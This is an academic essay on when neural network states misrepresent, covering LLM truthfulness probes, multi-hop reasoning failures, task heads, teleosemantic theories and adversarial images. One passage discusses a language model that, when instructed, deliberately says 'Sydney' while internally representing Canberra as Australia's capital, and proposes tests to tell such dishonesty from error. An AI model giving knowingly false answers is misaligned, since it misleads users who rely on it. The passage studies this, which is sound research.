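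In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) looked inside four language models for signs of whether their answers were correct, using ten sets of questions and other tasks. They trained probes to predict correctness from the vectors at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For one version of Mistral, a probe separated right from wrong answers to trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best measure based on the model's output probabilities.

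To compare this signal with the model's choices, they sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one the probe scored as most likely to be correct. For some kinds of question, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over the model's usual way of answering. The gains were large where the model was usually wrong but occasionally right, and small where it was already mostly right.

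These results are hard to interpret as failures to use a correct representation, because the probe reads a state that exists only after the model has produced an answer. The state at "Hartford" may mark that answer as correct, but when the model writes "New Haven" instead, it never computes that state, so nothing in the response compares the two answers. The researchers added that comparison by sampling 30 answers and ranking them, which the model does not do itself.

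*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) tested 12 models and traced the truthfulness signal inside them to two sources. One depends on information from the question, and the other comes from the generated answer itself. A signal of the second kind might reflect how plausible the answer looks rather than whether the model has retrieved the fact.

Orgad and colleagues also found that their probes transferred poorly between tasks that need different skills, so a single state for "this is true" is unlikely to explain the results. They did not test whether editing the signal changed the models' answers. The mismatch Laubrock found is more direct, because the model has already read the statement it has to judge.

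### A middle fact that arrives too late

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a language model can first retrieve John Lennon and then his wife, Yoko Ono. Models often fail at such two-step questions even when they can answer each step separately. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied these failures in six models. They excluded questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, as it would if it still answered "Yoko Ono" when the prompt omitted the song.

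Patchscopes, the method used to read the states, inserts a vector into a different prompt and lets the model continue. The second prompt lists names with short descriptions, so if the vector encodes John Lennon, the model tends to write his name and describe him. This partly answers the objection about probes, because the network itself decodes the state. In 41% to 78% of the failed cases, the middle fact appeared at the last token of the song's title.

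Biran and colleagues suspected that the middle fact often appears too late. A transformer runs through its layers only once, and the layers that store facts about John Lennon's marriage may come before the one where "John Lennon" becomes available. In a method they called back-patching, they took a state from a later layer and inserted it at the same position in an earlier one, so that the model could process it again.

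| Model | Layer where the middle fact appears, right answers | Layer where the middle fact appears, wrong answers | Wrong answers that back-patching at the title could fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% |

Back-patching provides unusually good evidence that a model failed to use information it already had, because it adds no information from outside. The state comes from the same model and prompt, and the researcher does not need to know the answer to make the edit. If moving a state to an earlier layer produces the correct answer, "Yoko Ono", the state already contained what the model needed, and the original error arose in later processing.

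The success rates are generous, however, because a question counts as fixed if any choice of layers works, and a model with 32 layers offers 496 choices. A late first step also does not explain all the results. In two of the six models, the middle fact appeared slightly earlier in failed cases than in successful ones, and one of those models benefited most from back-patching, so extra processing may help for other reasons. The title's vector also contains more than the middle fact, so the improvement from processing it further does not show that "John Lennon" was the neglected part.

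Later work suggests that models don't always recall the facts in a multi-step question one after another. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with up to four steps. In four-step questions that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer was readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate fact, at layer 5.6. They found no such reversal in two-step questions. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them, so failures can come from weak recall or poor selection. Even when LLaMA 3 8B could answer every separate step, it failed 41% of the two-step questions and 59% of the four-step ones.

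According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), Yu and colleagues found in 2025 that models often fail because the signal for the middle fact outweighs the signal for the final answer. In the example, the model would answer "John Lennon". Letting lower layers reuse information from higher layers at other positions substantially improved accuracy.

The network may also represent the middle fact correctly as an output, but in a format that the next step can't use as input. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes models that learned to produce a name as the answer to one question and to accept it as the subject of another, but didn't connect the two. Adding training examples that mapped each name to itself fixed the problem.

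### Weak signals and competing tasks

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied why a network might fail to act on a correct state that it normally uses. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, they varied how a prompt asks for the same thing. A prompt can describe a task, as in "The capital city of Japan is", or illustrate it, as in "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". Accuracy can vary greatly with the wording. When Llama-3.1-8B gave antonyms for the same words, it was four times as accurate on some prompts as on others.

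The study covered 13 models and 17 simple tasks, with the main results from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to each attention head's output and found that some heads decoded to a description of the task, such as "cities" for capitals or "opposite" for antonyms. They called these lexical task heads. A head qualified for a style of prompt if, in at least 10% of those prompts, one of its top ten decoded words was on a list of terms for the task. On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it. Other heads, called retrieval heads, decoded to the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

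To test whether the model uses the task heads, the researchers inserted the heads' average outputs into prompts that do not specify a task, such as "Japan:". The averages came from many prompts, so they carried information about the task rather than about any one answer. Depending on the task, this recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. Later layers therefore respond to the particular task these heads represent, and most probing studies lack evidence of this kind.

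When the model answered a prompt incorrectly, fewer of these heads were active and their outputs were weaker. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number or strength of active heads rose with accuracy as prompts included more examples. Yang and colleagues then replaced the heads' outputs on failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones. This corrected some of the answers. It also increased the number of retrieval heads that decoded to the right answer, which suggests that the task signal works by directing retrieval.

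One task was to name the company that makes a product. For "Bluesmobile", a car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, the expected answer is "Dodge", but the model sometimes gave the film's title. Given the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", it answered "America". The Hwasong-6 example is ambiguous because North Korea is both the missile's producer and its country. Prompts with this example produced weaker activity in the heads for producers and stronger activity in those for countries than prompts with clear examples, such as "Gmail: Google".

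These two mistakes look similar as a contest between signals. Let $t$ be the strength of the signal for the intended task and $c$ the strength of its strongest rival, and suppose that

$$P(\text{Dodge}) = \sigma(t - c)$$

| Prompt | Intended task, $t$ | Rival, $c$ | P(Dodge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Weak task signal, rival is the film | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| Ambiguous example, rival is the country task | 1 | 2.5 | 0.18 |

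The model can wrongly answer with *The Blues Brothers* instead of a company without representing anything falsely. The Bluesmobile is in fact associated with the film, and the task heads still indicate a company, but too weakly to outweigh this association.

When the network outputs the country, the correct signal and its rival are both about which task the prompt sets. "Siri: Apple" rules out countries, so a state that favours the country task is wrong about the prompt, and later layers use that state. We can treat the task heads together as one state, which then misrepresents the task, or treat the heads for each task as separate states, in which case a strong incorrect state overrides a weak correct one. Either way, the explanation includes a false signal, which the explanation of the film case does not need.

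The experiments don't fully separate these possibilities. For ambiguous prompts, Yang and colleagues measured the heads' activity and called the evidence initial. Suppressing the country heads would show whether they cause the error. The repair of failed prompts also replaced the heads' outputs instead of only amplifying them, so it could have corrected a false signal or strengthened a weak one. If amplifying the heads' original outputs on each failed prompt alone fixed the answer, we could conclude that the signal had been right but too weak.

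How to interpret a weak signal also depends on how later layers use its strength. If they use it as a measure of how likely a task is, a weak signal is closer to an undecided state than to a correct one that was outweighed. Yang and colleagues note that these heads account for only part of how models represent tasks, so a head with a weak output may not reflect everything the model encodes about the prompted task.

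### False statements that are not errors

A language model can also give a false answer because its prompt or training favours one. Suppose a prompt instructs a model to mislead a tourist about the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Sydney" although its internal state marks Canberra as the capital. This is dishonesty without misrepresentation of the capital. The accurate state may even help produce the false answer, since the model has to distinguish the capital from other cities to avoid naming it. In the two-step failures, by contrast, a correct state has too little influence.

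Researchers can partly separate dishonesty from error by also asking the question without the instruction to mislead:

| City that the state marks as the capital | Answer to a plain question | Possible answer when instructed to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Sydney |
| Sydney | Sydney | Canberra |

In the second row, a misrepresentation leads to a true statement, because a model that avoids the city it represents as the capital may name the real capital. An accuracy test under such an instruction would count this as a success.

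Most of the mismatches described above between internal states and answers are not evidence of dishonesty. Orgad and colleagues asked ordinary questions and counted every wrong answer as an error, whatever its cause. They suggest that training a model to predict likely words may let likelihood override truth when the two conflict, which would be another case of a competing influence outweighing a correct representation, without deception.

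Asking the question without the instruction to mislead is not a complete test, because the instruction might also change the internal state. The researcher needs to read the state while the model is under the instruction, and a truth probe trained on ordinary statements may not work in that condition. A more informative test would be to keep the instruction and change the state so that it marks Sydney as Australia's capital. If the model then stopped answering "Sydney", this would be evidence that it had been using the accurate state to choose its false answer.

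## Which cases count as misrepresentation, and why do theories disagree?

A frog catches prey by snapping at small, dark things that move past its eyes. Most of these are insects it can eat, but it will also snap at a lead pellet. The pellet does the frog no good, yet philosophers disagree about whether any state in its brain was wrong. The frog's eyes and brain worked as they always do, like a network that processes an unfamiliar input in its usual way.

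The verdict depends on what the state that triggers the snap stands for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* discusses three main candidates, and each gives a different pattern of errors:

| What the state represents | Edible beetle | Lead pellet | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Frog food | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
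| Something small, dark and moving | Correct | Correct | Wrong |

If the state means "something small, dark and moving", the frog was right about the pellet and merely unlucky that it wasn't food.

The frog's evolutionary history does not settle whether its detector's function is to detect small dark things or to detect food. The detector spread because it responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped frogs catch them and so get food. Each of these steps contributed to the detector's success, so either description fits, even if many small dark things in the frog's habitat were inedible. Philosophers have proposed many ways to choose between the descriptions, but according to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that none is convincing.

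### What the frog's state represents

In a 1995 paper, *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning*, the philosopher Karen Neander tied error to malfunction. As Shea reports her argument, a frog that snaps at a small black object that isn't a fly makes no error, because its detection mechanism is working properly.

Neander later based the argument on what a sensory system evolved to respond to. A frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected it for doing so. Evolution could select it for responding to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the state represents. The state can still be wrong, as when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

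This later theory also seems to allow errors without malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a colour-contrast illusion, in which something that isn't red may put a healthy visual system into the state it evolved to enter in response to red. "Error needs malfunction" is therefore a better summary of the 1995 argument than of Neander's final view. *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science* describes the later theory as an account of low-level cognition, which leaves out human concepts.

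Ruth Millikan's theory starts from the state's "consumer", the system that uses it. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same analysis to the alarm calls of monkeys. In the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey. That system helped keep frogs alive only when there was food where they snapped, so the state means "frog food" and is wrong about the pellet. The state only had to be right often enough for frogs to benefit, so it need not have been reliable.

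One objection is that this makes contents too specific. A frog that catches a fly while a crow stands nearby may not live to benefit from the meal, so perhaps the state should mean "food, with no crow nearby". The philosopher Paul Pietroski raised another objection with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them an internal state that red things trigger. The kimu with the mutation enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at something red. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason.

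Suppose someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, and the kimu walk towards it. On Millikan's theory, their state means roughly "fewer snorf this way" and is false, whereas on Neander's it means "red" and is true. Pietroski finds Millikan's interpretation implausible, because a kimu might never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. Millikan accepts this consequence of her theory and argues that what a state represents need not be what triggers it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could not represent anything as food, because it can't see that a plant is nutritious.

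Fred Dretske's theory says that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Dretske defines indication strictly. A state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ only if, in the relevant circumstances,

$$P(C \mid R) = 1$$

Learning can turn an indicator into a representation. As the philosopher Stephen Stich explains Dretske's account, an animal may have an internal state that indicates some condition but does not yet affect its behaviour. Conditioning then connects the state to a movement because the state indicates that condition, and indicating the condition becomes the state's function.

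Dretske used certain marine bacteria to show that it can be unclear whether a state misrepresents. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, they misrepresent in this case, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they do not. Dretske suggested that only a creature able to learn has states that are definitely about the distant condition rather than a nearby signal of it. Such a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same condition, so there is no fixed list of nearby signals that the state could represent instead.

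Barry Loewer replied that the list of cues is complete when the creature dies, because learning stops then. The reply applies even more directly to a network with fixed weights, whose list is complete when training ends. Dretske later dropped the requirement that content must involve learning, except for contents that explain behaviour.

Shea agrees with Millikan about the pellet. On his theory, the frog's state represents something like a flying insect or a nutritious flying object, and he doesn't expect such a simple system to distinguish the two. He argues that contents limited to what an animal can tell apart are poor at explaining failure, because they would not explain why a toad does badly after moving to a place full of small, dark, moving things that aren't flies. Neander's theory fits a different scientific question, how toads detect their prey. Shea agrees that more complex visual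 systems represent features such as size and shape before they categorise an object.

He also separates what a state represents from the cue an animal uses. He imagines a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools of water. Almost all the pools in its habitat are inside pitcher plants, and the frog finds them by the sight and smell of the plants. But spawning succeeds in any suitable pool, whether or not it is inside a pitcher plant, so the frog's state represents water.

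On Shea's theory, malfunction and misrepresentation can each occur without the other. An animal with no internal fault can misrepresent when its surroundings differ from those in which its behaviour developed. A damaged system can also be right by luck. For example, if a fault leaves a network permanently in its "cow" state, that state is true whenever a cow is in front of the camera.

### Verdicts on five network errors

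To apply these theories to networks, we have to give training the role that evolution or learning has in animals. The verdicts below are our inferences from the theories, not the theorists' published judgements. The first four cases involve an image classifier trained by feedback on labels, and the fifth involves a language model.

| Case | Neander | Dretske | Millikan and Shea |
|---|---|---|---|
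| **Damaged encoder.** Corrupted weights make a horse trigger the "cow" state. | Wrong. The encoder no longer responds as training shaped it to. | Wrong. The state fails to indicate what training gave it the function of indicating. | Wrong. Treating the animal as a cow earned rewards only when it was one. |
| **Strange setting.** A cow in snow triggers the "polar bear" state. | Correct if training favoured a response to any large animal on white. Wrong if it favoured a response to a bear's shape. | Wrong if the state's function is to indicate polar bears. | Wrong. There is no polar bear. |
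| **Adversarial image.** Tiny changes to a photograph of a panda trigger the "gibbon" state. | Correct if the changes add a pattern that training taught the encoder to detect. Otherwise wrong. | Wrong if the state's function is to indicate gibbons. | Wrong. There is no gibbon. |
| **Misleading cue.** Grass usually accompanied cows in training, and now a dog on a lawn triggers the "cow" state. | Correct. The state represents grass. | Correct or without content on the strict definition, wrong on a looser one. | Wrong. There is no cow. |
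| **Repeated falsehood.** The training text often repeats a false claim, and a state marks the claim as true. | Correct. The state responds to what texts assert. | Correct if its function is to indicate what texts assert. | Correct if the task is to predict text. Wrong if training rewarded true answers. |

All four theories agree about the damaged encoder. They disagree most clearly about the misleading cue, where the network is in the same position as the kimu. Its encoder learned to respond to grass, which helped only because grass went with cows. If the encoder can detect cows only by the grass, training can't have selected it for sensitivity to cows, because it never had any. The state therefore represents grass on Neander's theory. Millikan and Shea would say it represents cows, because responding to grass was rewarded only when the label "cow" was right, as it usually was.

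This disagreement affects a large class of network failures. Harding says that a change in inputs, for example, can cause an incorrect representation, but notes that followers of Neander's 1995 approach will usually deny that such cases are misrepresentations.

Under Dretske's strict definition, many network states would represent nothing, because the cues networks rely on are rarely perfect. When 95% of the training images with a grassy patch showed a cow, the encoder's response to the patch did not strictly indicate a cow. It did not strictly indicate grass either if the encoder sometimes responded the same way to green carpet. Dretske sometimes writes of the "maximally indicated state", which suggests a looser standard, but he never developed one.

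The repeated falsehood is the only case where Millikan and Shea's verdict depends on the task, as it did for the flat-earth pamphlet. If later training rewarded true answers, a state that marks claims as true may have helped because those claims usually were true. In that case, the state would misrepresent the false claim.

### Are adversarial images misperceived?

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered to make a network misclassify it, often so slightly that people can't see the difference. Small changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results to get a score $z$, and gives "gibbon" a probability of $\sigma(z)$. If an attacker changes every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score, the total change is

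$$\Delta z = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Changing each pixel by only 0.02, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), raises the score by 2 if there are 10,000 pixels and the weights are of size 0.01. If the original picture of a panda scored −1, the probability of "gibbon" rises from 0.27 to 0.73.

The arithmetic doesn't show whether the weights reflect anything real about gibbons. They might be an accident of training, in which case the attacker is exploiting a flaw. Or gibbon photographs might contain a faint pattern that people don't notice, and the attacker has added it to the panda image.

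*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) gives evidence for such patterns. The researchers altered training images slightly so that an existing network put them in a different class, then relabelled each image with the new class. To a person, the resulting collection looked full of mistakes, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". Yet a new network trained on this collection did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled images. It could have learned to do this only from the alterations, so they must have contained patterns that also distinguish real cats from other things.

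Preetum Nakkiran replied in the same year with a different kind of adversarial image. These images fooled the network they targeted, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images. Some adversarial images therefore contain useful patterns, while others only exploit a network's flaws. Researchers have to identify which kind they have before they can explain a particular error.

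If the panda picture has been changed only in a way that exploits a flaw, the "gibbon" state can count as wrong even on Neander's later theory. Training did not favour the encoder's response to that change. The response is a side effect of a system that otherwise works, like a colour-contrast illusion. The state would not count as an error on a theory that required a broken part, because nothing has broken.

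If the change adds a real pattern, the pattern resembles the frog's pellet. An early state that registers the pattern is correct, because the pattern is there. The later "gibbon" state is wrong by the standard of the task, because people labelled the training images by animal, and this animal is a panda. This is so even though people can't see the pattern, since a person who identified gibbons by a faint pattern that others had missed would still be wrong about this panda.

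Buckner (2020) asked whether these patterns are properties of the world that scientists could usefully study or artefacts of the way networks process images. An artefact can still be predictive, and a network that relies on a predictive artefact may do well on ordinary photographs. High accuracy on those photographs therefore doesn't show whether the network is using an artefact or a property of the world.

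Harding's framework defines a task by a particular set of inputs, so a researcher also has to decide whether that set includes altered photographs. If it contains only ordinary ones, the framework provides no standard for judging the network's state when it processes the altered panda. The state can be called incorrect only if the task includes altered photographs, which is reasonable if the network will have to deal with them.

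### Can a state be wrong every time and still be useful?

The states discussed so far are right in some central range of cases, as the cow state is in training. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) considers states that are almost never right. A type of state reliably misrepresents a property if most or all of the things it attributes the property to lack it, and it would make the same mistake again in similar circumstances.

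Colour experience may be an example. Some philosophers think that physical objects do not have the colours we see them as having. If they are right, our experience of a tomato as red is false in the same way every time. Mendelovici compares this to an admissions test that is supposed to measure aptitude but consistently measures something else, perhaps parents' income.

A state like this can still be useful. If you always see your car as red, you can find it in a car park by looking for red, even if nothing is really red. Mendelovici argues that this is a problem for theories on which a state represents whatever it tracked in certain favoured conditions, such as those in which it helped our ancestors survive. On these theories, the state cannot be false in those conditions. Yet a consistently false state could have helped our ancestors, just as seeing red helps you find your car.

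In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, Artiga (2014) replies that teleosemantics allows most such cases. Cockroaches run away when hairs on their abdomens detect a sudden movement of air. This response evolved because there was sometimes a predator, so the state that triggers it represents a predator, even though it is probably a false alarm most of the time. This meets Mendelovici's definition, which requires only that most of the objects lack the property.

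Artiga's example of a state that is never right comes from a toad raised in a laboratory where the only moving dark things are nutritious pellets. If the toad's state represents flies, the state will be wrong for the toad's whole life. Mendelovici objects that this error is unstable, because the pellets feed the toads and their states will soon come to represent pellets. Artiga replies that this change would require selection, which could take many generations.

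Artiga also cites the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller when large circles surround it. This example is less convincing because the state that represents the wrong size for this circle represents the right size for many others. Mendelovici also explicitly distinguishes such illusions from reliable misrepresentation.

In the remaining kind of case, a state represents one property, such as redness, but a different property, such as the way a surface reflects light, explains why the state evolved. Artiga agrees that teleosemantics rules out such cases but sees no problem, because the theory just is the claim that "a state represents whatever explains its selection". This describes the theory fairly but doesn't show that it is true. Mendelovici offers the colour case as a possible counterexample to that claim, so repeating the claim doesn't answer the objection.

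Artiga has a better argument for accepting the consequence. If we have experiences of red, and evolution favoured them because they represented red, then red things must once have existed. Mendelovici thinks it should not be so easy to prove that colours are real, but Artiga points out that scientists reason the same way about the fear of spiders. Some propose that mammals evolved this fear. Critics reply that only about 0.1% of spider species are poisonous, so the fear may have brought little advantage. Both sides assume that it could have evolved only if there were enough dangerous spiders.

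Shea doubts that a state in a simple system can be useful but always wrong if it affects behaviour in only one way. He compares such a system to a person whose degrees of belief we infer entirely from their choices. Different choices would lead us to infer different beliefs, so we could never find that the beliefs were systematically wrong. To find such an error, we would need separate evidence of the person's beliefs, such as what they tell us.

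A trained network could meet this condition if it used one state for two purposes. Suppose a car's network estimates the distance to an obstacle, and a display shows the estimate in metres. Engineers first train the network and display on measured distances, so the state that makes the display show "20" represents an obstacle 20 metres away. They then fix the display's weights and train the encoder further, this time rewarding only safe braking. The brakes respond too late, and the encoder learns to compensate by entering the 20-metre state when the obstacle is 30 metres away. In general, for a true distance $d$, it enters the state for

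$$d' = \tfrac{2}{3}d$$

The car now brakes well, but the display is wrong at every distance. The earlier training is a reason to say that the state still means 20 metres and is systematically false. Shea allows for a similar possibility in animals, when behaviour that developed in one setting is hard to change and "tricking" it brings a benefit in another. But the second round of training may also give the state a new content, "30 metres", in its role of controlling the brakes. Shea accepts that a state with two uses can have two conflicting contents. Without the display and its training, we would have no reason to choose 20 metres over 30.

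A network with fixed weights could also be like the laboratory toad. Suppose a farmer installs a cow detector to open a gate, but the farm has only brown horses, which the network mistakes for cows. The network's state is wrong every time, but it is always useful to the farmer, who wants the horses let in. Mendelovici's point about instability has little force here, because no further learning changes the network. Someone could argue that the farmer's decision to keep the detector is a kind of selection, but it has not changed anything inside the network.

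### Faces in electrical outlets

People often see faces in electrical outlets. Baker and colleagues use this example to illustrate two reasons for calling a state incorrect, one based on the system's task and the other on the format in which the system can use information.

Suppose that an electrical outlet and a real face produce exactly the same activity in the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds to faces. (This is only an illustration, since the study from which Baker and colleagues took their pictures did find differences.) If we consider correlation alone, the activity correctly represents "a face or something that looks like one". But if the region's task is to help identify other people, the activity misrepresents the outlet as a face.

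The format matters in the case described earlier, in which outlets and faces produce different activity but the rest of the brain can only decode it linearly and so treats some outlets as faces. A more flexible decoder would be enough to fix this. But when an outlet and a face produce identical activity, the earlier processing has to change, because no later processing can tell them apart.

Both reasons depend on assumptions that researchers bring to the system. A camera that focuses on people makes an error when its "face" state responds to an outlet. An app that looks for amusing faces in household objects could use the same network, and the same state would be correct. Baker and colleagues conclude that researchers may seem to disagree about what a state represents when they have only described the system's task differently. They could not tell which description to prefer by looking more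 closely at the network's activity.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word

We can test whether a disagreement is about facts by asking whether it would remain if both sides knew every weight in the network, its whole training history and the result of every intervention.

Evidence would settle many disputes. Researchers who disagree about whether a cow detector responds only to grass or also to the animal's shape can find out by changing the background. They can test whether an adversarial change contains a useful pattern by training a new network on it. Whether an encoder is damaged is also a factual question, as is whether the brain responds differently to outlets and faces.

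Neander and Shea could agree that the frog's brain is healthy, that the pellet is small and dark, that it isn't food, and that frogs evolved to snap at such things because they were usually food. They would still disagree about whether to call the frog's state a misrepresentation, because Neander assigns it a content to explain how the frog detects prey, while Shea does so to explain why the frog's behaviour succeeds or fails. It is harder to tell whether Mendelovici and Artiga would still disagree if they agreed on the facts. Their dispute is partly about whether colours exist, and Artiga allows that evidence from behaviour, the brain or introspection could in principle count against teleosemantics.

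The same distinction applies to BERT's handling of "waltzes". Suppose BERT's state responds to any word with a verb-like form, and later layers treat every such word as a verb. A follower of Neander could say that the state correctly registers the form, while a follower of Shea could say that it misrepresents a noun as a verb. Both would predict the same effect from every edit to the vector, and both could recommend further training on plural nouns that look like verbs.

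## What does misrepresentation explain that a causal account does not?

Anyone who has BERT's weights can calculate its output for "John danced waltzes across the room" layer by layer, without mentioning nouns or verbs. Saying that a vector misrepresented "waltzes" adds no step to this calculation, so it may seem to add nothing to the explanation.

Shea accepts that we can always give a causal description of how the environment affects a system's inputs, how those inputs lead through internal states to movements or other outputs, and how the outputs affect the environment. He calls this a "factorized" explanation, and for some systems it is all we need. He takes the example of a rifle from Ramsey. A finger pulls the trigger, the firing pin shoots forward, the charge ignites and the bullet flies out. We could say that the moving pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger, but this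 would only relabel one step in the causal chain. Talk of misrepresentation is useful only if a network's states differ from the firing pin in some way that matters.

### Success and failure in an environment

According to Shea, the factorized account explains why each internal state follows from the one before, whereas representations explain how a system achieves a result in its environment and why it sometimes fails to.

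They can do this because of what Shea calls bridging. For example, a monkey may learn to choose the larger of two collections of objects. The brain state that tracks the number of objects responds to many visual patterns and sounds, and it leads to different arm movements depending on where the objects are. A factorized account treats these as many separate causal chains. If we say that the state represents the number of objects, we can see what the chains have in common and explain a wrong choice by saying that the state represented the wrong number. Shea compares the factorized view to watching a teenager's thumbs during a video game without seeing the screen. The movements look arbitrary until we know what is happening in the game. The firing pin does no bridging, because one kind of cause always moves it and one kind of effect always follows.

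A part-of-speech state in BERT could pass this test. If many nouns in many sentences produce it, and later layers use it to process many constructions, then "BERT marks plural nouns that look like verbs as verbs" predicts that BERT will also have trouble with "The band recorded marches in the studio." The arithmetic for the waltz sentence doesn't predict this, and someone would have to repeat the calculation for the new sentence. But if the state affected the output for only one sentence, calling it a misrepresentation would add little, as with the firing pin.

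Shea claims only that content gives a better explanation than we would otherwise have, not that explanation would be impossible without it. With enough computing power, an engineer could run every sentence through the network and list the errors, but would still have to notice what the errors had in common.

### How an error should spread

Shea's second argument concerns whether particular internal states carry content. Some philosophers think we ascribe contents to a whole system as a convenient summary of its behaviour, without supposing that any particular part carries them. If particular states do carry content, a false one should lead to later errors that make sense given what it falsely represents, and it should not affect processing that comes earlier or doesn't depend on it.

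He illustrates this with a system that tracks moving surfaces. It first represents the colour and motion of small patches, then combines the patches to work out how each surface is moving. An error about the colour of a patch is likely to cause an error about the motion of a surface. If information flows only forwards, an error in combining the patches cannot cause an error about their colours.

Suppose six red patches move right and six green patches move left, all at a speed of 1. The system groups the patches by colour and averages each group's motion.

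| Fault | Colour states | Patch-motion states | Red surface | Green surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | Correct | 1 to the right | 1 to the left |
| Two red patches coded as green | Two wrong | Correct | 1 to the right | 0.5 to the left |
| Two red patches coded as moving left | Correct | Two wrong | 0.33 to the right | 1 to the left |
| Last stage halves the green speed | Correct | Correct | 1 to the right | 0.5 to the left |

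When the system codes two red patches as green, its estimate for the red surface is still correct, because the four remaining red patches all move right. Its estimate for the green surface is too slow, because the two miscoded patches move the other way. A fault in the last stage gives the same output, so we can distinguish the two faults only by looking at the colour states.

A causal account that includes every number would predict all of this too, so the pattern doesn't show that such an account leaves anything out. But the pattern does count against the view that contents are only a summary of behaviour. It also shows that someone who knows only that the system groups patches by colour, and that two red patches have been coded as green, can work out which estimate will be wrong and in which direction.

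### A test for networks

The same reasoning gives a test for the waltz sentence. Suppose BERT has an early state for the part of speech of "waltzes", a later state for the number of main verbs in the sentence, and a separate state that marks "John" as singular. If the early state falsely marks a verb and the later layers use it, we should find the following:

- The later state registers two main verbs, while the state for "John" is correct.
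- After a correcting intervention on the early state, the later state registers one main verb, the state for "John" doesn't change, and "grammatical" becomes more likely.
- An equally large edit to some unrelated part of the early vector does not have these effects.

Correcting the later state should also improve the verdict and leave the early state wrong, but this would be weak evidence. Within a single pass through a network like BERT, later layers cannot affect earlier ones, regardless of what the states represent. The more informative predictions are that the dependent state recovers and the independent one stays the same.

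Researchers also have to find where the error starts, because a state computed correctly from a false one will usually be false too. *MemDerive* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, locates the failure at a step that is wrong even though all of its inputs are right. It checks each step by asking the agent about it, without looking inside the model. It also warns that a wrong step alongside a wrong answer does not show that one caused the other.

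An early error may fail to spread because the network has another route to the answer. Liu and colleagues, in their work on multi-step questions, treat a model's answer as a mixture of one route that goes through the intermediate facts and another that recalls the answer directly:

$$P(\text{answer}) = w\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{steps}) + (1-w)\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{direct recall})$$

Suppose the weight $w$ on the steps is 0.4 and each route normally gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. If a false intermediate fact reduces the first route's probability to zero, the right answer still has a probability of 0.54. The false state has made the right answer less likely, but the model's top answer may not change.

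### What experiments have found

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studies how models recover from damaged prompts. Garg and Beck deleted, replaced or misspelled words, and found that models often gave the right answer anyway. They then ran a damaged prompt and replaced the states at some positions with those from the undamaged prompt, one layer at a time. In a ten-layer model they had trained on number sequences, a replacement at a damaged position in the first layer had about 20 times as much effect on the right answer's score as one at an undamaged position. By the third or fourth layer, replacements at damaged positions had almost no effect, and those at undamaged positions had a larger one. Five existing language models showed a similar shift.

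The timing fits Shea's view, since a correction can help only if it comes before the rest of the network has used the state. But Garg and Beck measured the score of the right answer, not whether particular later states changed from false to true. The original states may not have been false either, because if someone replaces "seven" with "the" in a prompt, a state that registers "the" is correct about the prompt.

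*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) followed the effects of typing errors through the layers of five models. In some models, the states for prompts with and without errors differed sharply in the early layers but became similar again by the middle. In others, the difference grew towards the output, and within a family of models it grew more in the larger ones. However, the study measured the angle between states, and two states can differ greatly without either representing anything false.

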